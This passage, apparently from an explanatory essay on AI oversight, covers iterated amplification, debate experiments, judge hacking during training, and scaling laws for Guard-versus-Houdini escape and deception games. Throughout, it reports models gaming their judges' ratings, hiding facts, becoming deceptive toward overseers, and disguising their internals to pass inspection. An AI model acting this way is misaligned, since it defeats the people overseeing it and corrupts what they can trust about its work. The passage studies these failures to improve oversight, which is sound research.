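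Imitation leads towards a tree that contains only people, and designers have some hope of making the whole tree safe because they can choose and instruct those people. Approval leads towards a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person who relies on an earlier model trained the same way. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, since any of the models might game its ratings. Training on approval also directly rewards a model for fooling the person, so the model may be more likely to hide facts when somebody inspects it.

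The argument for approval is again that judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a model trained on approval might find arguments that no tree of people would produce. It might also find bad ideas that sound convincing, and if these take years to fail, training on approval will seem to work better than it does. Hubinger mentions a compromise in which the person rates an answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. This removes the model's incentive to persuade, but the result has the same limits as the tree of people. Christiano wanted to keep reinforcement learning anyway, because he didn't see how developers could compete without it.

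Mistakes can build up from round to round. Suppose each person or model adds a 1% chance of error, and a conclusion is right only if all ten smaller answers are right. Then $M_0$ is wrong 1% of the time, $M_1$ is wrong $1 - 0.99^{11}$, or 10%, and $M_2$ is wrong $1 - 0.99^{111}$, or 67%. If the errors were independent, the person could put each small question to five copies and take the majority answer, which would keep the error rate close to 1% however many rounds there were. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't remove.

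Hubinger also worries that the people in the tree might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, or that ideas might spread through the tree because they are catchy. A model might also become deceptive and then help oversee its successor. As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes that the person and the current model regularly inspect the new model for signs of deception. Together they are at least as capable as whatever the new model learned to copy, but the new model may do the same work more efficiently and so become stronger than they are. Even a stronger overseer might miss deception if it is easier to hide than to find.

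Amplification also assumes that people can split any hard question into easier ones. If a problem needs an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, more rounds of amplification won't solve it.

### Concepts the overseer has never met

Byrnes doubts that an overseer could evaluate an AI's plans when they depend on new science. His example in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* is a nanotechnology plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Neither Hugh, the overseer, nor the copy of Hugh inside the AI has heard of these, so neither can tell whether the plan is brilliant or disastrous.

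One reader replied that the AI didn't start out with the concept. Either the concept is nonsense, in which case Hugh should reject the plan, or the AI built it from other concepts that are closer to ones Hugh knows. Designers could reward the AI for explaining how it built the concept until the simulated Hugh understood the steps well enough to rerun the experiments himself.

People do learn this way. Students master in a few years ideas that took physicists decades to develop. But a few years is much longer than the week Christiano had in mind, and the AI might invent new concepts faster than anyone could learn them. If the simulated Hugh is a neural network whose weights no longer change, he might not be able to learn them at all. Byrnes has argued that such a network couldn't learn a whole unfamiliar subject from a textbook, and following the AI's explanations would require the same kind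 of learning.

Rewarding an agent for its explanations also rewards it for convincing ones, even if they are false. Wen's team trained small models that learned to defend wrong answers more persuasively. Asking the agent for experiments that Hugh can repeat is a better test, because he can check the explanation against the results. This works less well for plans that people can try only once.

Byrnes rejects amplification altogether. He expects systems built that way to be too weak to pose much danger or to offer much protection against more powerful AI.

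### Whether arguments help a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a related method for helping an overseer, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Debate might help with the cat pictures, since the opposing system would have a reason to reveal any hidden message it could find. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

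*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

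The improvement is real, but guessing would have given 50%. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read the debate and the researchers combined their answers by weighted vote.

With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it had with people. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of similar AI judges, those in a minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

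In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate works. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic and argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The researchers scored the judges on how well they classified both right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with consultancy. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

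The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. With a critic, Gemini 3 Flash scored 14 points higher as a judge of the stronger model's solutions. Its critic could point to a specific inconsistency, which is easier to verify than a whole solution. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it.

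Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the agent to give more like it. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The problems also all had answers that a program could check, but Hugh would most need help with problems that don't.

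### When the agent trains against its judge

Those experiments tested judges on answers that nobody had optimized to fool them. Arthur would learn from its judge over many rounds, so a judge who is accurate at first may not remain accurate.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics, using a frozen AI judge to supply the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised.

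| Judge of the smallest model | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Answers that are correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two models improved by about five points, so the judge had limited that model's gains. The smaller model hardly improved even when rewarded for correct answers.

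The mistakes that got through were simple. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution, though it was almost five times the size of the model that wrote it. Informed oversight is about flaws that only the author can see, but this one was visible in the solution itself.

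Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end of it. A judge's lead over the model predicted this less well, though 12 combinations weren't enough to separate the two explanations. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that Hugh will be safe as long as he stays a little ahead of Arthur. Hugh also has to be a good judge in absolute terms, because Arthur learns in training to exploit whatever mistakes Hugh makes.

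A critic can slow this process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. If a share $r$ of the judge's votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the critic received $1-r$, so each gained by exposing the other's errors.

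With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small. The stability is more useful, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

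In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues also limited its criticisms to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They think debate training will probably lead to such tricks unless designers restrict the players. The opponent that protects Hugh from Arthur is another agent seeking his approval, so he must be able to judge both.

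### Larger gaps and hidden reasoning

Amplification depends on a chain in which each model helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

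$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A player with a 400-point advantage in a game wins 10 times out of 11. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that a chain of Guards would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 66% chance of overall success.

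| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that the best chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These chances fall further for stronger systems. The figures are extrapolations from simple games between older models, and a model pretending to escape may not behave like one that is really trying to. The differences between the games are more informative than the figures. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at misleading them. In the programming game, general ability helped the attackers more than the Guards. Smarter attackers more often wrote flaws that worked, though they were no better at concealing them.

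*FormalJudge* (2026) also found that AI judges became much less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they judged grew, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Judges that used formal verification, which checks claims by strict logical rules, stayed more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter judge using this method did far better on agents ten times its size than the best ordinary judge. The method suits claims that can be stated precisely, such as whether a file exists, more than judgments about whether a plan is wise.

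Hugh could learn more if he saw how Arthur reached its decision. This is partly possible with current models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. But as Arbital points out, Hugh would also have to understand something about how Arthur's mind works. Hubinger warns that if designers train a model to pass inspections of its inner workings, it may learn to disguise them instead of becoming safe. If they inspect it only after a stretch of training, it may already be deceptive and hiding the signs.
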